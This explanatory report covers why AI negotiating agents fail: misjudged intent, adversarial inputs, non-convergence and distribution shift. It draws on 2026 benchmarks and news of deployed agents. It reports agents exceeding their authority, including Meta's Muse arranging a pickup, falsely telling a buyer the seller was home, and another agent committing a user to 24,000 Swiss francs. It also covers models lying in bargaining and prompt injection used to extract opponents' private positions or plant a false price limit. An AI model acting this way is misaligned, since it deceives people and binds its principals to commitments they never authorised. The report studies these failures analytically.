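# Why AI systems trained to negotiate still fail with unfamiliar and adversarial counterparts

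## How learned negotiators work and what counts as a failure

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a software agent makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, human or software, is its counterpart. For a long time, programmers wrote the agent's rules by hand, specifying the opening price, how much to concede and when to stop. A learned negotiator instead uses a trained model to decide what to offer, how to reply and when to accept. The model may be a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, or a much smaller policy, meaning a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next move.

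AI agents trained to negotiate can do well against the counterparts they practised on and badly against others. They fail in four main ways: they misjudge what the counterpart or their own principal wants, act on messages written to exploit them, fail to end talks, and behave oddly in conditions their training did not cover. To distinguish these failures from bad luck, one needs to know the game, how an agent acquires its behaviour, and what makes an outcome bad.

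### The bargaining game

The seller of a second-hand desk chair will accept no less than $40, and the buyer will pay no more than $60. Each knows only their own limit, which economists call a reservation price. Any price from $40 to $60, the zone of possible agreement, leaves both people at least as well off as no deal. A party's surplus is what they gain from a deal compared with walking away. At a price of $52, the buyer's surplus is $8 and the seller's is $12. The two surpluses add up to $20 at any price in the zone, so each dollar off the price moves a dollar from the seller to the buyer.

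Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If *b* is the buyer's limit, *s* the seller's and *p* the price, a deal gives the buyer *b* − *p* and the seller *p* − *s*, and no deal gives both zero. The buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), which at $52 is 8/20, or 40%. They set a party's utility at minus infinity when the price is beyond that party's own limit, so no gain from other deals can make up for it. The dollar loss is still finite, since a buyer with a $60 limit who pays $66 for the chair is $6 worse off than with no deal.

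Walking away is sometimes the best move. If the buyer's limit were $35, no price would suit both sides and the right result would be no deal. At first, neither side knows whether a deal is possible. They can find out only by making offers, and both have reason to hide their limits, since a buyer who reveals a limit of $60 invites a demand for $60. Bergemann and colleagues cite a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It shows that when both limits are private and it is uncertain whether any price would suit both sides, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if people take part voluntarily, have no incentive to misstate their limits and receive no outside subsidy. Even faultless bargainers will therefore miss some worthwhile deals, so a machine should not be expected to miss none.

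Bargainers also talk, which makes outcomes harder to measure, because a message like "I could maybe do 55" contains a price but binds nobody. The simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built separates messages from binding offers. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that the software executes. One command makes a binding offer, another accepts or rejects the counterpart's offer, and a third sends a message in ordinary language. The model can also look up past prices, wait for a reply, or quit. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. Before each set of commands, the model writes reasoning that the counterpart does not see. The software logs every offer and acceptance, so a program can compute both parties' surplus without anyone having to interpret the messages.

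Outside the laboratory, the distinction between filler and commitment is less clear. In a marketplace chat, a model may generate "sure, come by tonight" as filler, but the person reading it may take it as a promise.

### Three ways to build a learned negotiator

Imitation learning, which for language models is called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to copy recorded moves. Bergemann and colleagues produced their recordings by having DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargain against itself in the simulator. They filtered the transcripts, cut each one into samples, and used these to train the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. In the sample for turn five of a negotiation, for example, the model received the instructions, the item description and turns one to four, and had to produce turn five. Filtering removes some poor examples, but the copying itself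 does not score outcomes, so a concession in the remaining transcripts counts as correct whether or not it was wise.

Far smaller models can learn in the same way. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which software shippers and carriers negotiate rates. The imitation-trained policies use negotiation distance instead of dollars for both input and output. On this scale, 0 is the worst deal the agent may accept and 1 is its ambitious target. For a chair buyer with a limit of $60 and a target of $45, a price of $54 lies at (54 − 60)/(45 − 60) = 0.4. A policy can therefore apply what it learned on an $800 freight route to a $3,000 one, provided that the software around it computes the two end points correctly.

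In reinforcement learning, the policy plays many negotiations, and moves that lead to a higher reward become more likely. Because training takes so many negotiations, the practice partner is usually simulated. Bergemann and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only partner and randomly assigned the trainee to buy or sell. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which it played the same negotiation eight times. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation.

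In the chair example, suppose for simplicity that the reward is the buyer's surplus in dollars. Over eight attempts, the trainee buys at $50, $52, $54, $54, $56, $56 and $58, and leaves once without a deal. The rewards are 10, 8, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 0, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The $50 purchase gets an advantage of (10 − 5)/3, or about +1.67, so training makes the moves in that attempt more likely. The attempt with no deal gets about −1.67, so its moves become less likely. The method also limits how much a single update can gain from shifting the model's probabilities, and it penalises drift from the initial imitation-trained model.

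Two features of this set-up matter for the failures that can follow. First, the policy learns what counts as success only from the reward. Bergemann and colleagues concluded that the reward in their experiment did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a losing deal. Second, the practice partner is fixed. The researchers had good reasons for this, since a fixed partner gives the policy a stable target, and two models that train against each other can drift together into degenerate habits. But it also means that all of the trial and error takes place against one counterpart with one style.

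A developer can also use a general language model without training it further, by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator states the role, the hard limit and the formula for utility, and it forbids any deal with negative utility. It prescribes a check before each decision (identify the offer, recall the limit, calculate the result, decide) and adds expert advice, such as opening aggressively and making smaller concessions over time. The model's negotiating ability comes entirely from its general training and this prompt. Bergemann and colleagues suspect that general training partly explains the lapses recorded in earlier studies, because it rewards fluency and agreeableness, while bargaining requires holding to a number through many rounds of pressure.

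In practice developers combine these methods. The Qwen3 models went through imitation first and reinforcement second.

Researchers were training agents to bargain in words before today's language models existed. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues introduced "Deal or No Deal", a task in which two parties divide a set of items by talking, without knowing how much the other values each item. They trained a single network both to write the dialogue and to choose the split. A year later He and colleagues published CraigslistBargain, which was built on second-hand listings. They used one component to choose each move and another to put it into words, so that a person could inspect the strategy. In 2022 Meta's agent for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, combined a language model with a planning module and played at a human level. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues observe that the two earlier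 projects tested their agents in isolated two-party talks, against a fixed pool of humans or copies of the agent, and never among rivals who wanted the same deal.

### Negotiating agents in use in 2026

Procurement departments were early adopters of AI negotiators. Pactum, a Californian company that sells negotiating agents to large firms, is the best documented vendor. Pactum (2026) says that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises use its agents, including the drug maker AstraZeneca. In a March announcement, Pactum (2026) explains that buyers can negotiate themselves or leave it to agents that deal with many suppliers at once. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) relays a claim on Pactum's website that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. The same article describes Gain,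 a Tel Aviv company whose agent "Natalie" negotiates with suppliers over email and chat. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, also lists Maersk and Vodafone as users and stresses that the resulting contracts are binding.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the software. It is decent evidence that large firms let software close supplier deals, but weak evidence of how well the software bargains. The vendors' announcements also don't make clear how much of the bargaining a trained model decides and how much written rules decide. The supplier deals do show that real negotiations often involve more than price. When Walmart and a supplier negotiate whether payment is due after 60 days or 90, the vocabulary from the chair example still applies, but each side's gain depends on several terms together.

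Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in the United States in September 2026. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reports that it reads a user's e-mail, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. In a typical case, described in *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* in Singapore's The Business Times, Muse offered to try to lower a columnist's internet bill by phoning the provider and asking for the retention team. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access the agent gets.

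A separate system, Sentinel, enforces that decision. Muse can suggest an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a user can limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step begin to approve by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks under permissions the user gave earlier. This is a reasonable compromise, but some commitments then rest on a permission the user granted days before, with other things in mind.

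Muse had more than 10 million users by November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, but that figure covers every use of the agent, and DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents of any kind. Many shopping agents do not haggle. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet buys at checkout after the user has reviewed the item and the total. Walmart's new tools, described in The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, let a customer set a spending limit for an agent or require approval for each transaction. These controls show how an agent's authority can be defined explicitly, as an amount, a scope, or approval for a single purchase.

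### Losing deals, missed deals and unauthorised commitments

Three outcomes count as failures, whatever caused them. A losing deal leaves the agent's principal worse off than walking away. A missed deal is a negotiation that ends without agreement although a zone of possible agreement existed. An unauthorised commitment binds the principal to something the principal never approved. An observer can identify all three without a theory of what happened inside the model. The chair example illustrates each, along with the results people most easily mistake for them.

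| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $52 | $8 | $12 | Sound for both |
| Deal at $59 | $1 | $19 | Modest for the buyer, no failure |
| Deal at $66 | −$6 | $26 | Losing deal for the buyer |
| Deal at $37 | $23 | −$3 | Losing deal for the seller |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | Missed deal |
| No deal, buyer's limit is $35 | $0 | $0 | Correct walk-away |
| Deal at $52, with a promise to collect tonight that the buyer never approved | $8, less the cost of the promise | $12 | Unauthorised commitment by the buyer's agent |

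A losing deal is a failure for only one side. At $66, the buyer's agent has failed and the seller's agent has done very well. A missed deal is a failure for both, because either side could have prevented it by conceding. It is also much harder to detect, since only an observer who knows both sides' limits can tell it from a correct walk-away. Researchers can count missed deals in a simulator because they set both limits themselves. Nobody knows both limits in a real market, so missed deals leave hardly any trace, and the incidents that reach the press are overpayments and promises.

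An agent can stay within its price limit and still exceed its authority, for example by buying two chairs at $45 each when its user wanted only one. People can also disagree about what an agent was authorized to do. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* covers a keyboard sale by a Toronto man, who complained that Muse had agreed to a pickup he never approved. However, he had allowed Muse to answer buyers, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

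This report does not count modest deals as failures, although they can cost more in total than deals that exceed the buyer's limit. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises simulated retail negotiations with the models of that time. Buyers with a weaker agent paid around 2% more than they did when the two agents were equally capable, and sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. An extra 2% on a hundred $52 chairs comes to $104, whereas paying $66 for one of them exceeds a $60 limit by only $6. A firm with thousands of contracts might sensibly worry more about the small overpayments. But a buyer who pays $59 is still better off than one with no chair, and how far the price rises from $52 to $59 is a matter of the agent's skill. An agent that goes above $60 has broken the one instruction that made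 it safe to delegate the negotiation.

### Why the share of talks that end in a deal misleads

Developers like to report their agent's deal rate, which is easy to collect. Bergemann and colleagues define it as the number of agreements divided by the number of negotiations, and they point out that it includes agreements that harm one of the parties.

The listings in their five-model tournament show how much this can distort a comparison. Of 600 listings, 400 had a zone of possible agreement and 200 had none. A faultless pair of agents (setting aside Myerson and Satterthwaite) would close only the 400, for a deal rate of 67%. A pair that agreed to everything would score 100%, but 200 of its deals would leave at least one side worse off. A pair that missed half of the good deals and closed all of the bad ones would also make 400 deals and match the faultless pair's 67%. Counting the two groups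 separately fixes this. A higher deal rate is better among listings with a zone, but among those without one every deal is a failure, so the deal rate is the failure rate.

Even among worthwhile deals, the rate doesn't measure how good the terms are. In the freight market simulated by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a matching procedure pairs shippers with carriers after the talks, so an agreed deal can still fall through if a party prefers another. One policy, trained by reinforcement learning against rival agents, kept its match rate above 91% in every market condition. In two of the three conditions, it nevertheless earned less than all eight of its rivals on the shippers' side, so choosing a shipper's agent by match rate alone would have meant picking the lowest earner. The simulator forbids a shipper's agent to offer or accept a price beyond its limit, so the policy's deals were poor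 but not loss-making.

The choice of measure also affects how the agent behaves. If a developer includes closing deals in the reward, reinforcement learning will produce an agent that closes deals, including some it should have rejected.

### When conditions differ from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions and counterparts an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Separating four kinds of shift is useful in negotiation because the remedy for one may not help with another.

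Goods and prices can change. Bergemann and colleagues drew 2,332 products from Craigslist listings and Amazon price histories and set aside 11.5% of them for testing, so their test items are new but come from the same sources. The simulator uses a formula to set the buyer's and seller's limits. For a chair that Craigslist lists at $100, it takes $50 as the historical low and $100 as the high. It then draws the seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of the low, which is $30 to $45, and the buyer's limit from between $20 and $105. The $40 seller and the $60 buyer fall within these ranges. A seller who refuses anything under $70 does not, because no seller in the simulator has a limit above the historical low. An agent trained there has never negotiated with such a seller, but a chair shortage would produce many of them.

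Counterparts can change too. A policy trained only against GPT-4.1 may later face another company's model, a hand-written bot or an impatient human. Each opens, concedes and bluffs differently, so habits that worked in training may be useless or harmful against a new counterpart. Of the four kinds of change, this is the hardest to avoid because the principal seldom chooses the counterpart.

Market conditions can shift while the goods and the individual counterparts stay the same. The best measurement of how this affects a negotiator comes from the freight tournament, where de Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran nine kinds of negotiator on each side of the market. They created scarcity by removing two of the nine from one side, and they rotated through all 36 possible pairs so that the choice of pair favored no design. One carrier policy had been trained by reinforcement learning in isolated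 negotiations only. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. The researchers had frozen the policy, so the difference came from several carriers now competing for each shipper. The matching procedure gives a shipper the cheapest carrier it can get, and in isolated practice the policy had never reached an agreement and then lost it to a cheaper rival. The size of the drop is specific to this simulator, where prices are synthetic and every participant is software, but the more general finding is that a policy can go from best to nearly useless without itself changing.

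A mismatch in technical set-up does as much damage as the other three kinds. A trained policy needs its inputs in the form used in training. If the remaining time was given as a fraction in training but is given as a number of turns in use, the policy will misread how much time is left and respond to the wrong situation. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues confirmed a mismatch of this kind in the policy that matched often but earned little, and traced its losses to it. They also ran language models on a single workstation with a limit of 90 seconds per reply. One of them, deepseek-r1:70b, matched only 2.5% of the time because it kept hitting the limit, so its match rate doesn't measure its skill at bargaining.

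An adversarial input is a message or other input that a person or program chooses because it makes the agent act against its principal's interest. It is a kind of distribution shift, but ordinary shifts hit an agent's weak spots only by chance, while a counterpart who wants the agent to overpay can try many messages and keep the one that works. Good average performance under ordinary shifts is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack. PYMNTS describes an entrant in a large MIT tournament that got opposing agents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in material that it reads as part of its task. Hard bargaining is different, though the border is not sharp. A steep opening price or a bluff about another customer is a normal part of negotiation, and any competent negotiator should withstand it. A note in the chair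 listing stating that "the buyer's limit is now $70" is an adversarial input, and if it works, it does so because the model does not reliably separate its principal's instructions from other people's text.

### A $60 limit and a price of $66

Suppose the buyer's agent agrees to pay $66 for the chair. The buyer is $6 worse off than without a deal, and because her limit was $60, the agent has also bound her to a price she never authorised. Such outcomes do occur in experiments. In one simulated sale that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and the agent bought it at a "discount" for $900. Because the buyer expressed a hope and not a limit, one could argue about whether the agent broke an instruction or misread a vague one. The chair buyer set a firm limit, so the question there is how her agent came to exceed it.

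The agent may have misjudged the buyer's intent. Perhaps she wrote that $60 was her limit and that she really needed a chair this week, and the agent took her urgency as permission to exceed the limit. It could also have misjudged the seller's intent. If the seller writes "someone else has offered me $65" and the agent accepts this as fact, it may conclude that $66 is the lowest price the seller will take. Even if that conclusion is true, walking away would still have been right, because $66 is above the buyer's limit.

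Alternatively, the seller planted the false note about the $70 limit, and the agent acted on it. In this case, the agent's own check works as designed, but it finds $66 acceptable because it recalls that limit and compares the price with it.

A failure to converge can contribute to an overpayment, though it doesn't cause one by itself, since talks that never end produce no deal. Suppose the seller has held at $66 and the agent at $58 for eight rounds, repeating the same two messages. In the tenth and last round, the agent has to accept or leave, and it may accept if its training rewarded agreements. Non-convergence can also occur during training, when two policies that train against each other cycle through strategies without settling. The developer may then release a version from a phase in which buyers paid too much.

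Another kind of failure is anomalous behaviour. For example, a seller asks for $58, which is within the buyer's limit, and the buyer's agent offers $66. Bidding above the asking price serves no bargaining plan, and the agent did so without pressure or a planted message. The listing may have used a format absent from the training data, such as a price in Canadian dollars or a separate delivery fee.

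The price is $66 in all of these cases, so it cannot identify the cause. A complete log can help, because a developer can replay the negotiation with one thing changed. If the agent stops at $60 once the planted note is removed, the note was responsible. If it stops at $60 when the buyer's remark about needing a chair this week is removed, the agent had misread her. Often more than one change will lower the price, because one problem can make another worse. A stalled negotiation gives a hostile seller more turns to try out messages, and an unfamiliar currency makes it harder for the agent to notice that a stated limit is wrong.

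## Misjudged intent

A negotiating agent has to work out what two parties want, and it can be wrong about either. It misreads the counterpart when it gets the seller's limit wrong, believes a bluff, or takes a joke such as "I'd sooner burn this chair than take $45" as a refusal. It misreads the principal when it buys something she did not want or agrees to something she did not authorise. As long as the agent keeps to the buyer's $60 limit, misreading the seller may get her a worse price or lose her the chair, but misreading the buyer can lead the agent to drop that limit.

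Both errors can occur without an attacker. An adversarial input can read like a bluff, but a seller picks it because it works on this particular agent, whereas a seller bluffing about a rival customer would tell any buyer the same story.

### What "final offer" tells a buyer

The agent has to infer the seller's limit from prices, concessions and words. A signal is informative only if different kinds of seller send it at different rates.

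Suppose that half of all sellers are firm and will not lower their price again, while the other half are flexible. In the agent's training, firm sellers say "final offer" 80% of the time and flexible sellers 20% of the time. Of 100 sellers, 40 of the 50 firm ones use the phrase, and so do 10 of the 50 flexible ones. So 40 of the 50 sellers who say it are firm, and the phrase implies an 80% chance of firmness. This is Bayes' rule, in which *F* stands for a firm seller and *m* for the message:

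P(*F* | *m*) = P(*m* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*m* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*m* | not *F*) P(not *F*)] = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

Now suppose that the flexible sellers the agent meets after deployment also use the phrase 80% of the time. Forty firm and forty flexible sellers then use it, so the probability that a seller who uses it is firm is 50%, the same as before the seller spoke. Flexible sellers have an incentive to make this change, because the phrase earns them a better price as long as buyers believe it.

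An agent that relies on an outdated estimate of how likely the seller is to be firm loses the buyer money. Suppose the seller asks $56 and calls it final. If the agent accepts, the buyer gains $4. If it insists on $48, a flexible seller gives in and the buyer gains $12, but a firm seller leaves and the buyer gains nothing. Accepting is the better choice only if the chance of firmness is above two thirds. The agent's old estimate is 80%, which makes insisting worth 0.2 × $12 = $2.40 on average, so it accepts. The correct chance is 50%, which makes insisting worth $6. By accepting, the agent gives up $2 per negotiation on average and pays each flexible seller $8 more than necessary.

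These overpayments stay within the buyer's limit, so they are poor deals but not losses. The opposite mistake makes the buyer miss deals entirely. An agent trained among sellers who all used the phrase loosely will insist on $48. If it then meets sellers who mostly mean it, it will miss a deal in 80% of those talks.

The chance that a seller who uses the phrase is firm also depends on how many sellers are firm. In a slow market where only 20% are, the chance is again 50% if firm sellers still use the phrase 80% of the time and flexible sellers 20%. So an agent can misread a seller because sellers talk differently or because the mix of sellers has changed. A language model rarely calculates any of this explicitly. Its training leaves it with a tendency to treat certain phrases as meaningful, and a developer cannot look up the rates behind that tendency and correct them.

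### Tracing a misreading to the agent

When two language models bargain and one overpays, an observer cannot easily tell whether that model misread its counterpart or the counterpart behaved erratically. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that simulates the counterpart using rules the researchers fully know.

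Before each negotiation, the software draws a type for the counterpart: a reservation price, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees none of this. The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its reservation price. Otherwise, it is more likely to accept when it is more urgent, the offer is better or the deadline is closer. When it makes a counter-offer, it moves a fraction of the way from its last price to its reservation price. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts move further, aggressive ones move less, and the software adds random noise. GPT-5.2 puts each move into words but does not affect the price.

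The agent has to infer a counterpart's type from its moves, and very different types can make the same move. Suppose a chair seller drops from $70 to $64. A relaxed seller with a limit of $40 would get there by conceding 20% of the $30 between the starting price and the limit, and an urgent seller with a limit of $55 by conceding 40% of $15. If each then conceded the same percentage of the remaining distance, their next prices would be $59.20 and $60.40. A little noise could hide that $1.20 difference, even though the relaxed seller can go $15 lower.

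Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through 1,800 negotiations each, with the same draws for every model. A third of the negotiations had no zone of possible agreement. They compared the models with simple rules that, with each offer, concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit. The models also estimated the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The benchmark's belief error averages the errors on all three. For stance it uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probabilities and the truth and so penalises confident mistakes most.

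In the results below, the share of surplus counts a missed deal as zero.

| Agent | Share of surplus | Possible deals closed | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.260 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 |
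| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 0.237 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0.242 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| Best fixed rule (concede 30%) | 38.7% | 99.9% | – |

The models differed far more in how much they earned than in how accurately they judged their counterparts. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but came ninth on surplus. GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model that earned less than every fixed rule, judged its counterparts slightly more accurately than Gemini-3.1-Pro did. For every frontier model, belief error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds despite the additional evidence, and stance contributed the most to it. These errors were measured on the beliefs the models reported, which may not drive their offers.

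All 13 models earned less when the tone of a simulated counterpart's messages reflected its stance than when the messages gave nothing away, although the extra information should have helped a good reader. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine models it was statistically distinguishable from zero. A 6.3% loss on the chair's $20 surplus is $1.26. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models concede too much to a warm counterpart and react badly to a pushy one. When they repeated the test with 11 models and real Amazon price histories, the loss shrank for all of them, probably because a known market price was a more reliable guide than tone.

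The researchers then gave each model the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type in every round, calculated by Bayes' rule. In a separate condition, they told the model the type itself. They measured how much each kind of help closed the gap between the model's usual earnings and those of a near-optimal policy. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed 1% of the gap. Revealing the type closed the rest and raised its earnings above those of the near-optimal policy, which is possible because that policy is an approximation. The probabilities closed 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20 and slightly reduced the earnings of GPT-4o-mini, which earned little even when it was told the type.

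So a better estimate may not be enough, because current models seem much better at acting on facts than on probabilities. An agent that learns there is a 50% chance that the seller is firm still has to decide whether to insist on $48.

Misreadings in TERMS-Bench seldom led models to accept deals at a loss. In negotiations with no zone of possible agreement, 12 of the 13 models never reached an agreement, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 0.17% of cases. Each model's instructions stated its own limit as a firm number, which kept the cost of a wrong guess about the other side small. But small costs can add up over a series of negotiations. When Zhang and colleagues chained negotiations together and charged the models running costs, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions and Grok 4.20 in one of four.

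### Bluffs and credulity between models

The counterparts in TERMS-Bench follow formulas, whereas *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) let language models bluff each other. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice, salt and soap. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. A zone of possible agreement always existed. Depending on the negotiation, both sides knew both price limits, only one side did, or each knew only its own. An uninformed agent knew only the range from which the other's limit was drawn.

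GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargainers, graded the transcripts with access to both limits. Its honesty scale runs from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpfulness against the agent's own interest. Its credulity scale runs from 0 for ignoring the other side's claims to 4 for trusting them completely. On both scales, 2 is neutral. The researchers use these words as metaphors for behaviour and do not attribute intentions to the models.

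When only one side knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across the five models, which means it made misleading statements more often than it told flat lies. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Some lies were blunter, and a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. The uninformed side was mildly credulous, at 2.25 to 2.69. When neither side knew the other's limit, credulity fell below 2 for all but one of the models. The models should have been more sceptical of a counterpart that knew both limits than of one that knew only its own, but they were less so.

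In all five models, the informed liar got less of the surplus than its uninformed counterpart, although bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side captures most of it. An uninformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer took 70% of the surplus from a seller who knew both limits, which would mean a price of about $46 for the chair. An uninformed Sonnet seller took 68%, or a price of about $54. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.5, whose uninformed buyers took 59%.

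Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side drifted towards it. They also write in one passage that credulous agents conceded to their own disadvantage, but their price data show those agents gaining. A trusting reply to a false claim evidently need not hurt the agent if its next bid stays low. The informed side had nothing to infer, because it knew exactly what the other would pay, yet it still gave way, much as the models in TERMS-Bench gained little from correct probabilities.

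Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, was trained for profit in one role by reinforcement learning while an untrained copy played the other. Trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus in the condition they had trained in, and trained sellers pushed it up by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. The buyers also became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. The increase was only 0.11 points, but it recurred in about ten separate training runs, so practice at bargaining does not automatically make an agent more sceptical of its counterpart's claims. When one model trained in both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer deals closed.

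With the stronger of the two trained sellers, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on average. The price is the midpoint between the buyer's bid and an ask no higher than that bid, so a buyer pays more than its limit only if it bids above that limit. The result shows how badly a weak agent can fail against a stronger counterpart, but not that the buyer misread the seller. Reinforcement learning against one fixed buyer also searches for whatever works on that buyer, so the seller's behavior is close to an adversarial input.

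### What the principal wanted and allowed

An agent can misjudge what its own buyer wants because people give short instructions and leave much unsaid. Her intentions should still be easier to read than a seller's, since she has no reason to bluff her own agent. Two incidents from 2026 show what an agent can do when its instructions are incomplete.

Matt Robb, the Toronto consumer technology reviewer whose keyboard sale went wrong, had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, and Muse was handling his Facebook Marketplace messages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, a buyer called Usman asked one Saturday whether the keyboard was still available. He got an immediate yes, agreed on a price and received Robb's address. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* (2026)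 gives the agreed price as $10.

Screenshots posted by Robb and described by NDTV Profit show that Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was away. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to Usman from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened. Robb replied that Muse must never agree to a pickup without checking with him, as quoted in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address, finalised a sale deal*.

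Robb is no longer the only source for the exchange with the buyer, Usman. The Guardian reviewed messages and spoke to Usman, who had thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. It is less certain what Robb had authorised. He told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes, he also said that he had given Muse standing permission to answer buyers but had expected it to ask for approval again before anyone visited. NDTV Profit notes that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account explains why Muse acted as it did. Muse later wrote that it had never asked for consent, but a model's explanation of its own conduct is also generated text and cannot establish the cause.

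Sharing the pickup address is easier to defend than Muse's other actions, because buyers need to know where to collect a keyboard and an agent could plausibly infer that a seller who enters an address wants them to have it. Permission to answer messages is a weaker basis for accepting a lower price, even if haggling is normal on Marketplace. Muse also told a waiting buyer that Robb was at home, which was false regardless of what Robb had authorised.

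The other incident involved more money, but much less is known about it. According to the Romanian news service Știrile ProTV, which retells a case The New York Times reported in March, an American entrepreneur asked an AI agent to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated and committed him to paying 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had not authorised. Știrile ProTV does not identify the agent or the counterpart, quote the entrepreneur's instructions, or report whether he had set a spending limit or ever paid. The case is therefore decent evidence that an agent made an expensive unauthorised commitment, but weak evidence of why it did so.

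If the entrepreneur gave only the goal, the agent had no reservation price and had to guess one. A person might assume that "get me a speaking slot" does not mean "at any price", or that a bill of this size needs a phone call first. An agent that takes the goal as the whole instruction will treat payment as another way to reach it.

Even a good guess about the principal's wishes can be the wrong basis for a deal. The buyer in the earlier example set a limit of $60 and added that she really needs a chair this week. If her agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a chair is now worth $75 to her and a 30% chance that it is still worth only $60, buying at $66 has an expected gain of 0.7 × $9 − 0.3 × $6 = $4.50. The agent should still not buy, because she set the limit so that nobody would take this gamble for her. The agent can also ask her, and unlike most sellers, she has every reason to answer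 truthfully.

### Whether people or stronger models misread less

People often misjudge each other in negotiations. A human assistant might also have given out Robb's address, and many human buyers believe a false "final offer". Neither TERMS-Bench nor *Used Car Salesbots?* compares the models with people, so these experiments cannot show that the models are worse than people at judging intent. Zhang and colleagues name human studies as a next step.

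But even if the average person were just as bad at judging intent, some human buyers' mistakes would cancel out because people misread sellers in different ways. Copies of one agent all read "final offer" the same way, so if that reading loses $2 per negotiation, a thousand copies lose $2,000, and a seller who learns how one copy reacts has learned something about the rest. TERMS-Bench supports this concern, since bargaining style varied much less when one model faced different kinds of counterpart than it did between models.

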